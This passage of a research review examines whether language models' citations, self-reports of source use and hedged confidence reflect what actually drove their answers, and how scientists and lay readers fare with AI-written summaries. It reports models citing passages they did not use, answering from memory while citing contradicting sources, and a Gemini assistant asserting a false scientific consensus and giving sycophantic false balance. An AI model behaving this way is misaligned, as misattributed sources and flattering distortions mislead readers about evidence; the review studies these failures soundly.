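Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller Qwen model and added a comparison without the planted phrase. When the model had already cited a passage for something else, it cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the planted phrase and 100% of the time without it. A high rate for such passages can therefore result from how the researchers chose them, which may have inflated Wallat and colleagues' 55%.

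Their main, stricter measure counted only cases in which the citation for the same claim moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage. This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers inserted four words from its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

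Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited the altered passage because the prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and that passage now contained the words of the answer. The switch to citing it also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong number. In either case, the number doesn't reliably show where the answer came from.

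They also tested three models that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning to train them to search and answer questions. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was slightly worse on one set. The rewards depended mainly on the final answer, so this training did not reward the models for citing the passage they had used.

### Changing what the source reports

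A more direct test is to change a fact in the sources. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number used the passages, while one that gives the original number, which no longer appears in them, answered from memory.

When the researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages, a Qwen model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When they changed the first iPhone's release date to 1967, it answered 1967. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models included citations in 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their other answers.

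The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A model can reasonably reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to contradiction. The first version of their test accidentally left the original date in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the rates.

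Even so, the test may underestimate how much models rely on memory in ordinary use, when the passages are usually right and agree with what the model remembers. The 7-billion-parameter model could give the date without passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the false passages for 191 of those. This shows that a passage can override the model's memory, but it doesn't show whether the date came from the passage or from memory when the two agreed.

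Abbas and colleagues also found that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim couldn't tell which answers came from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible for ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the model's date from every passage. The software missed a contradiction that a person comparing the dates would have noticed.

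One possible remedy is to let the model cite its own memory as a source, as *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) proposes. If the model did this accurately, readers would know which claims came from memory rather than from a document.

### Removing a source from a summary

A verdict on a dispute usually depends on several sources, so changing one date won't test it. Researchers can remove a whole source instead. Suppose a model summarises the supplement dispute from four sources:

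1. a small trial that found a benefit
2. another small trial that found a benefit
3. a large trial that found none
4. a commentary arguing that people in the small trials could guess which treatment they had

The model's conclusion is "The supplement probably has little or no effect [3]." To test this citation, researchers generate 20 summaries from all four sources, another 20 from the same sources to measure how much the verdict varies when no source is removed, and 20 more after each removal of a source. These invented results show how many summaries contain the same verdict.

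| Sources supplied | Same verdict, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All four | 16 |
| All four, second batch | 14 |
| Without source 1 | 15 |
| Without source 2 | 16 |
| Without source 3 | 5 |
| Without source 4 | 6 |

With all four sources, the average is 15, and chance would rarely move a batch by more than about five. Removing the large trial moves the average by much more than that, so the citation to it is faithful. Removing the commentary moves it nearly as much, although the model didn't cite the commentary for the verdict. The citation is incomplete because readers wouldn't know that the verdict also depended on an argument against the small trials.

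Neither small trial seems to matter when removed alone, but each may make up for the absence of the other. The same can happen in a reasoning trace when deleting any one sentence leaves the answer unchanged. To check, the researchers would have to remove both trials at the same time.

If the verdict had stayed at about 15 without the large trial, the model might have relied on memory or found the trial's result in the commentary. Researchers could then remove all four sources to see whether the model reaches the same verdict from memory alone, or reverse the trial's result wherever it appears. They could also replace a removed source with an irrelevant one of similar length, in case the model is responding to having less text.

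In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) sort sources into similar categories. They label a cited source "used" if removing it changes the output and a "hallucinated citation" if it doesn't. The second label is too strong, because another source may contain the same information. Their measure also compares single answers by the words they share, so a harmless rewording counts as influence. Their threshold flags about half the sources by design.

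*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) scores a document's influence by generating several answers and comparing how much their meanings vary with all the documents and with only that one. When the researchers planted a document to produce a wrong answer, it had the highest score in 86% of cases. Asking the model to identify the document worked almost as well. Because the score measures only variation, a source that always led to "it works" when supplied alone would get the same score as one that always led to "it doesn't".

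### Whether models can report their sources

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) checked models' own reports of what information they had used. They asked each model to end its answer by naming any supplied information it had relied on. Then they removed the supplied information and generated four more answers. When the original answer matched the information, they counted the information as influential if at most one of the four new answers also matched it, and as not influential if at least three did.

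In a test of 11 leading models, nine mentioned only 1–31% of the user suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini mentioned 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of those that made no difference, so its reports were hardly more useful. These results may not apply to documents, which models cite more often.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models to write this line correctly, using suggestions, retrieved passages and other kinds of information. Their scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, where guessing scores 0.5, and some of the improvement carried over to prompts with conflicting sources. When one of the models was trained to acknowledge a suggestion only in its reasoning trace, its final line still scored 0.50. *SelfCite* (2025) also uses removal in training, to reward citations to text that the claim depends on.

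Four answers may be too few for a disputed question. If a model gives a particular verdict half the time, with or without a source, there is a 31% chance (5/16) that that verdict appears at most once in four answers, so the rule would often count the source as influential when it had no effect. Zhou and colleagues used mostly factual questions, to which a model's answers probably vary less.

### What "the evidence is mixed" reports

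A summary's expressions of confidence can also mean two things. "The evidence is mixed" may describe the literature, which readers can check against the sources, or the model's own uncertainty, which they would have to check by asking the model again to see whether its answers vary.

A model's own uncertainty can differ completely from the uncertainty in the research it summarises. A model that summarises conflicting trials of a supplement 20 times might say each time that they conflict, which is a confident and correct report on an uncertain literature. It might instead write "the supplement works" in 11 summaries and "the supplement doesn't work" in 9, without any hedge, so a reader who saw only one wouldn't suspect the variation. If the trials all agreed, the model might still call them mixed because it was unsure how to read them, and its readers would believe in a scientific dispute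 that doesn't exist.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined faithful uncertainty by the gap between how decisive a claim sounds and how confident the model is in it. For one claim, the score is

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

where confidence can be the share of repeated answers that agree with the claim. The verdict on the supplement appeared in 30 of the 40 summaries from all four sources, so its confidence is 0.75. If "probably" conveys a probability of about 0.75, the score is 1. A flat "the supplement has no effect" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.75. Too much hedging also lowers the score. Yona and colleagues found that the models of the time were poor at conveying their uncertainty.

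To measure decisiveness, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses another model to judge from the hedges how likely the writer thinks a statement is to be true. That model ranked expressions such as "almost certain" and "unlikely" sensibly. But people interpret hedges very differently, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out, so a sentence that is faithful for one reader may mislead another.

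*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to match its hedges to its confidence. It scored an average of 0.78 or 0.80 on factual questions, depending on the set of hedges. If the average gives every level of confidence equal weight, this would be only slightly better than a model that wrote "maybe" after every answer, which would score about 0.75. *MetaFaith* (2025) also calculates the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which a constant "maybe" can't improve.

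The newest of these studies, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), adjusts the hedges after the model has answered. Its method did better than prompting across several models and sets of questions. The most reliable signal the study tested was how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, which takes a lot of computation to measure. The improved hedges therefore don't show that the model can report its uncertainty unaided.

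A hedge can be faithful without being justified. If a model misreads the large trial in the same way 20 times, its answers will be perfectly consistent, so a firm statement of its mistake will score 1. But the score, like Pres and colleagues' consistency measure, can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

Researchers can test what a hedge depends on by changing the sources. Suppose they replace the two small trials with large ones that found no benefit. If "probably" reflected the conflict, the model should now use firmer wording. A "probably" that stays in all 20 summaries may be only a habit of style. The model may also have copied its caution from the commentary, which researchers could test by making the commentary sound more certain without changing its argument.

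### Testing a whole dispute map

No published study appears to have tested whether a whole dispute map is faithful to the process that produced it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) comes closer than most. It changes a fact in the source and measures whether the model then assigns the same summary a lower probability, as it should if the summary contains that fact. But each of its 160 summaries covered only one document, drawn from a set of 68, and the study was designed to detect omissions, not to test citations or verdicts.

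Testing a map would take many runs. With 40 sources, generating 20 maps without each source would take 800 runs, and doing the same for every pair would take 15,600 more. Researchers would also have to match claims between maps that group the same studies under different headings. If the system searches for its own sources, removing one paper may lead it to fetch another. Keeping the search results fixed would show how the sources affected the writing, while letting the system search again would show how much the map depended on that paper being available.

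## Studies of scientists and lay readers who use the output

Specialists who read a summary of disputed research can compare it with the literature they know. Most other readers can only judge whether it sounds right and perhaps open a few of the sources. Hardly anyone in either group will generate the summary hundreds of times to find out what it depended on.

### Thirteen climate scientists and an assistant

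*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini to write a report on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation. This system of currents carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Scientists disagree about whether it has already weakened and whether it is near a tipping point, beyond which it would collapse. Nobody can run an experiment to settle these questions, so the best available answer is a joint assessment by experts.

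The work took five weeks in November and December 2025 and had three phases:

1. The assistant wrote an outline, and eight of the scientists revised it over 16 versions.
2. The assistant expanded the revised outline into a draft of 3,475 words with 26 references. The scientists divided the sections among themselves and, over 78 versions, produced 8,269 words with 79 references.
3. The assistant merged the sections, and four scientists corrected the result over ten more versions. The final report has 7,918 words and 67 references.

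The scientists could edit the text themselves or highlight a passage and tell the assistant how to change it. They could also search about 1,660 papers the team had collected in advance. In total, they were logged in for 46 hours and 33 minutes.

### What the sentence counts measure

To measure the model's contribution, Buck and colleagues matched sentences in the draft from the start of the second phase with sentences in the final report. Two sentences match if they express a common theme or concept. Gemini did the matching, and one of the authors checked all of it. This gives two scores:

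retention = draft sentences with a match / all draft sentences = 123 / 131 = 93.9%

intervention = 1 − final sentences with a match / all final sentences = 1 − 120 / 288 = 58.3%

The final report has more than twice as many sentences as the draft, so the scientists could keep nearly all of the draft and still add most of the final text.

A sentence counts as retained even if the scientists reversed its meaning, so retention does not necessarily mean they approved of it. In the draft, the model wrote that scientists had reached a consensus that the circulation is weakening, largely because of human activity. In the final report, this became a statement that several lines of evidence suggest it "may have weakened". The assistant had also expanded the draft from an outline the scientists had revised, so some of the 93.9% reflects scientists keeping their own ideas.

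The 58.3% is uncertain in the other direction because Buck and colleagues count every final sentence without a match as human work, even though the assistant carried out about 80% of the revisions, often on detailed instructions. Gemini's estimate, which nobody has validated, attributes about a quarter of the revised content to the model. The scientists probably decided what most of the new sentences should cover, but they didn't write all of them.

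### An error that got through the first review

According to Buck and colleagues, the claim of consensus was one of the two most consequential errors that the scientists corrected. The versions in the appendix show that the assistant's first outline contained the phrase "Consensus on ongoing AMOC weakening", which was still there after the scientists' 16 versions. The assistant then turned the phrase into a full sentence, added that humans were the cause, and cited a single article. The scientists removed the claim only when they revised the sections.

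Eight specialists worked on the outline and left in a claim that the group later rejected, so expert review doesn't guarantee that such an error will be caught the first time. The scientists may not have treated the outline's contents as findings, since it was only a sketch, but one of them objected in a message to a co-author that it stated key findings before anyone had assessed the evidence.

The other major correction was to the confidence ratings. The draft gave medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since pre-industrial times. The final report gives low confidence that a long-term decline can be attributed solely to human influence. Buck and colleagues call this a downgrade, but the second claim is different and harder to establish. The evidence that the scientists added is more important. Reconstructions from sea surface temperatures suggest a weakening of about 15% since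 the mid-20th century, but those based on heat exchange between sea and air, which the draft had left out, show no decline between 1963 and 2017. Buck and colleagues thought the assistant seemed to smooth over such conflicts to give a unified account.

The assistant made other errors that would matter in any summary of disputed research. It sometimes took a single number from one source when asked to combine ranges from several. It dated the state of knowledge to late 2023 or early 2024, although the draft cited papers from 2025. When a scientist pressed it to include a study with conflicting results, it could create false balance through sycophancy, giving that study far more space than the many other studies justified.

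### The tipping-point dispute before and after

The section on the tipping point grew from 606 words to 1,662 in the second phase. These are the main differences between the draft and the final report.

| | Draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| What is disputed | How near the tipping point is | Whether there is one, and how near |
| Statistical warning signs | Studies have "raised alarms" about imminent collapse | Studies suggest a higher risk of collapse this century |
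| Direct measurements since 2004 | Not used in this section | They fit climate models and don't indicate a collapse in mid-century |
| Delay between crossing the threshold and collapse | Not mentioned | Possibly up to 1,300 years |
| Works cited | 3 | 12 |
| Confidence in the timing of a collapse | Low | Low |
| Confidence that emissions raise the risk | Medium | Medium |

The draft described the dispute reasonably well. It gave the evidence for an approaching tipping point and for greater stability, and it explained that the statistical warning signs can be false alarms. Its citations were poor. For the IPCC's judgement that a collapse before 2100 is very unlikely, the assistant cited two other papers, one of them a warning of a forthcoming collapse. The final report cites the IPCC itself.

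The scientists quadrupled the number of works cited but left both confidence ratings unchanged. The ratings came from the revised outline, where they were labelled as placeholders that the later assessment would replace. They may have been right, or the scientists may have grown used to them. A second group of scientists who had never seen the draft could have shown whether specialists would reach the same ratings independently, but the study had no control group.

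The final report doesn't fully resolve the dispute either. It gives the IPCC's judgement that a collapse this century is very unlikely, and shortly afterwards includes a table that lists a collapse under realistic warming as highly plausible in models corrected for a known bias. Both can be true, since a collapse could come after this century, but readers have to work that out themselves.

### Estimates of the time saved

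Buck and colleagues asked the scientists how long a contribution like their own would take without the assistant. Nine gave estimates, mostly between 100 and 200 person-hours, so most of them seem to have answered for the whole report. If so, the assisted work was two to four times as fast. But when asked directly about the speedup, four of the 13 scientists put it at more than ten times, which would imply over 465 hours for the whole report without the assistant. Some of these four may have been thinking only of their own part. One scientist who had logged two hours estimated that the same contribution would normally take 16.

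The logged time is approximate because it includes some idle time and leaves out both work done elsewhere and the time needed to collect the 1,660 papers. No comparison group wrote the same report unaided, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from the model rather than from the deadline or the convenience of having everything in one editor.

The 13 scientists who gave these opinions are among the study's 16 authors, so they were not independent of it. Four of the 16 list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, which developed the assistant, so at least one participant must have that affiliation. Even so, eight of the scientists saw the assistant agree too readily with users. Four didn't trust it at all to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence, and none trusted it completely.

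Four of the scientists agreed that the first draft had narrowed their thinking, three disagreed and six were neutral. These answers are weak evidence either way because they are people's own reports of what influenced their judgement, like the answers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. Buck and colleagues nonetheless take some reassurance from the lack of a majority.

### Tests inside Cochrane reviews

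*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, by project leader Gartlehner, describes the project of the same name (CESAR), which tests AI tools in 10 to 15 updates of real Cochrane reviews. Unlike the climate study, CESAR has a comparison group. The researchers compare how people alone, people with a tool, and the tool alone screen abstracts, screen full texts and extract data. They assign the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, at random.

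The design comes from drug trials that test several treatments against a shared control group, adding new treatments and dropping poor ones during the trial. For screening, the researchers drop a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that finds 90% of 500 relevant studies is dropped because the interval reaches only about 93%. If there were only 50 relevant studies, the interval would reach about 96%, and the tool would stay in because it might still be good enough.

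CESAR also aims to measure how errors affect a review's conclusions, which Cochrane describes as a first. In the example of the nine supplement trials, if a tool missed one of the seven small trials, the precision-weighted mean would hardly move from 0.06. If it missed one of the two large ones, the mean would rise to 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Because that interval excludes zero, a single screening error would have made a useless supplement look slightly effective.

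People make such errors too. About 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain mistakes, mostly minor ones, according to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026). When a tool's output differs from a human reviewer's, the reviewer may therefore be the one who made the mistake.

CESAR does not appear to have published results yet. In September 2026, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later in the year. RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He discloses this and reports no personal interest in the company. None of CESAR's tasks requires a tool to weigh conflicting trials or write a conclusion, which is the hardest part of summarising a dispute.

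### When lay readers rely on an answer

The climate scientists could correct the claim of consensus because they knew of evidence against it or could find some. Lay readers usually have to decide whether to accept an answer from the answer alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied which features of an answer affect that decision, using questions whose correct answers were known. Ideally, people would accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

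Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Visible inconsistencies, such as an explanation that contradicts itself, also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they helped less when the answer was right.

The benefit of sources depends on their quality, and according to the study, junk or broken links presumably wouldn't help. The more common problem may be a working link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. A reader who only glances at such a page will find it reassuring.

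Inconsistencies in a draft can protect readers, although developers naturally try to remove them. In the third section of the climate draft, the assistant expressed medium confidence that the circulation had weakened, but in the conclusion it claimed a consensus. An alert reader could have noticed the mismatch and become suspicious of both statements. If the assistant had claimed a consensus throughout, the draft would have been harder to doubt.

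Evidence on screen can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with help from retrieved passages or a model's explanation. People without help had little confidence in their judgements, while those with help were more confident when they were right, but their confidence also averaged above 0.6 out of 1 when they were wrong. Retrieved passages produced more of this confidence than explanations did. This is consistent with the finding that sources improve decisions, but the people who still go wrong may be harder to persuade.

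### Longer explanations and greater confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied two features of explanations, one of which was the wording of uncertainty, and asked people how confident they were that the model's answer was right. People were least confident when the explanation included "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the explanation sounded certain. This is encouraging because people respond sensibly to hedges, so readers will benefit if developers can make hedges match a model's real confidence.

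The other feature was length, and longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader's confidence averages 70% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones. If longer explanations raise these averages to 80% and 70%, the reader is more confident in both, but the gap between right and wrong answers is still 10 points.

Some of the explanations came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are out of date, but the finding is about readers, who have changed less than the models have. It is also relevant to research summaries, because models tend to write long ones, as GPT-5.1 did in the comparison with Cochrane reviews.

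*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) is the closest thing to a recent replication. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Hase and Potts gave their simulator the same test. With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

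Practice may explain part of the rise in confidence, because the phase with explanations came second. A gain of two points could also be due to chance. People did worst when the follow-up question reversed something the original had assumed, with 36% correct without explanations and 40% with them. This type of follow-up is the closest to asking whether the supplement doesn't work after asking whether it does. On this evidence, the woman would become more confident that she understood the model's answer but not much better at predicting that it would reverse.

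Reading a longer trace may not help her either, since even trained judge models struggled to pick out the steps that mattered.

### Two advisers who disagree

Another way to help readers is to have a second model argue against the first. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultation with one. The systems could refer to evidence, but the judges saw only the arguments. The researchers balanced true and false claims across both conditions. People judged more accurately after a debate.

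A debate gives a false claim an advocate and as much time as the truth, but the warning about false balance may apply less to debates because debaters answer each other. A summary that lists the views of homeopaths and then of doctors leaves the reader to compare them, whereas a good opponent would point out that the homeopaths' trials were poor. For the supplement, a model arguing that it works could cite seven successful trials, and its opponent would surely reply that the two large ones found no effect.

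But the claims in this study were more controversial with the public than among specialists. They had accepted answers, so the researchers could mark each judgement right or wrong, which nobody can do for the Atlantic circulation. A debate could also persuade people of the right answer but leave them thinking that scientists are evenly divided, and an accuracy score wouldn't show that.

The study also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with AI systems as judges, and these results are less useful than the ones for people. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge could have scored about 80% by always answering "true".

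### The illusion of understanding

In 2024, Messeri and Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could create illusions of understanding in scientific research, in which people believe they understand more than they do. Buck and colleagues summarise the danger as fluent explanations that mask shallow reasoning. Their summary describes a flaw in the text, but even a well-reasoned explanation could leave readers overestimating their understanding. To demonstrate the illusion, researchers would have to measure both how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do.

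The experiments on lay readers come close to showing an illusion of understanding. Longer explanations raised confidence without improving judgement, and explanations of GPT-4's answers raised confidence far more than they improved predictions. But participants rated their confidence in an answer or a prediction, not their understanding of a subject, and someone can be sure that an answer is right while knowing that they don't understand why. In the studies of sources and debate, some ways of presenting information helped people judge more accurately, so the illusion isn't inevitable.

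The climate study supports the warning less clearly. The scientists rewrote the conclusion, tripled the number of references in the second phase and reported little trust in the assistant, which they probably wouldn't have done under a strong illusion. But the claim of consensus survived their first review. The study measured the text they produced and didn't test what they learned. A scientist who spends two hours correcting a fluent draft may learn less about the literature than one who spends 16 hours writing from scratch, even if the two texts are equally good.

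Researchers could test for the illusion with the supplement trials. One group would read a model's summary and another would read the abstracts, and both would rate how well they understood the disagreement. They would then answer a question whose answer was not stated in either text, such as what they would conclude if the small trials had used twice the dose of the large ones. If the summary's readers rated their understanding higher but gave worse answers, that would be strong evidence for the illusion.
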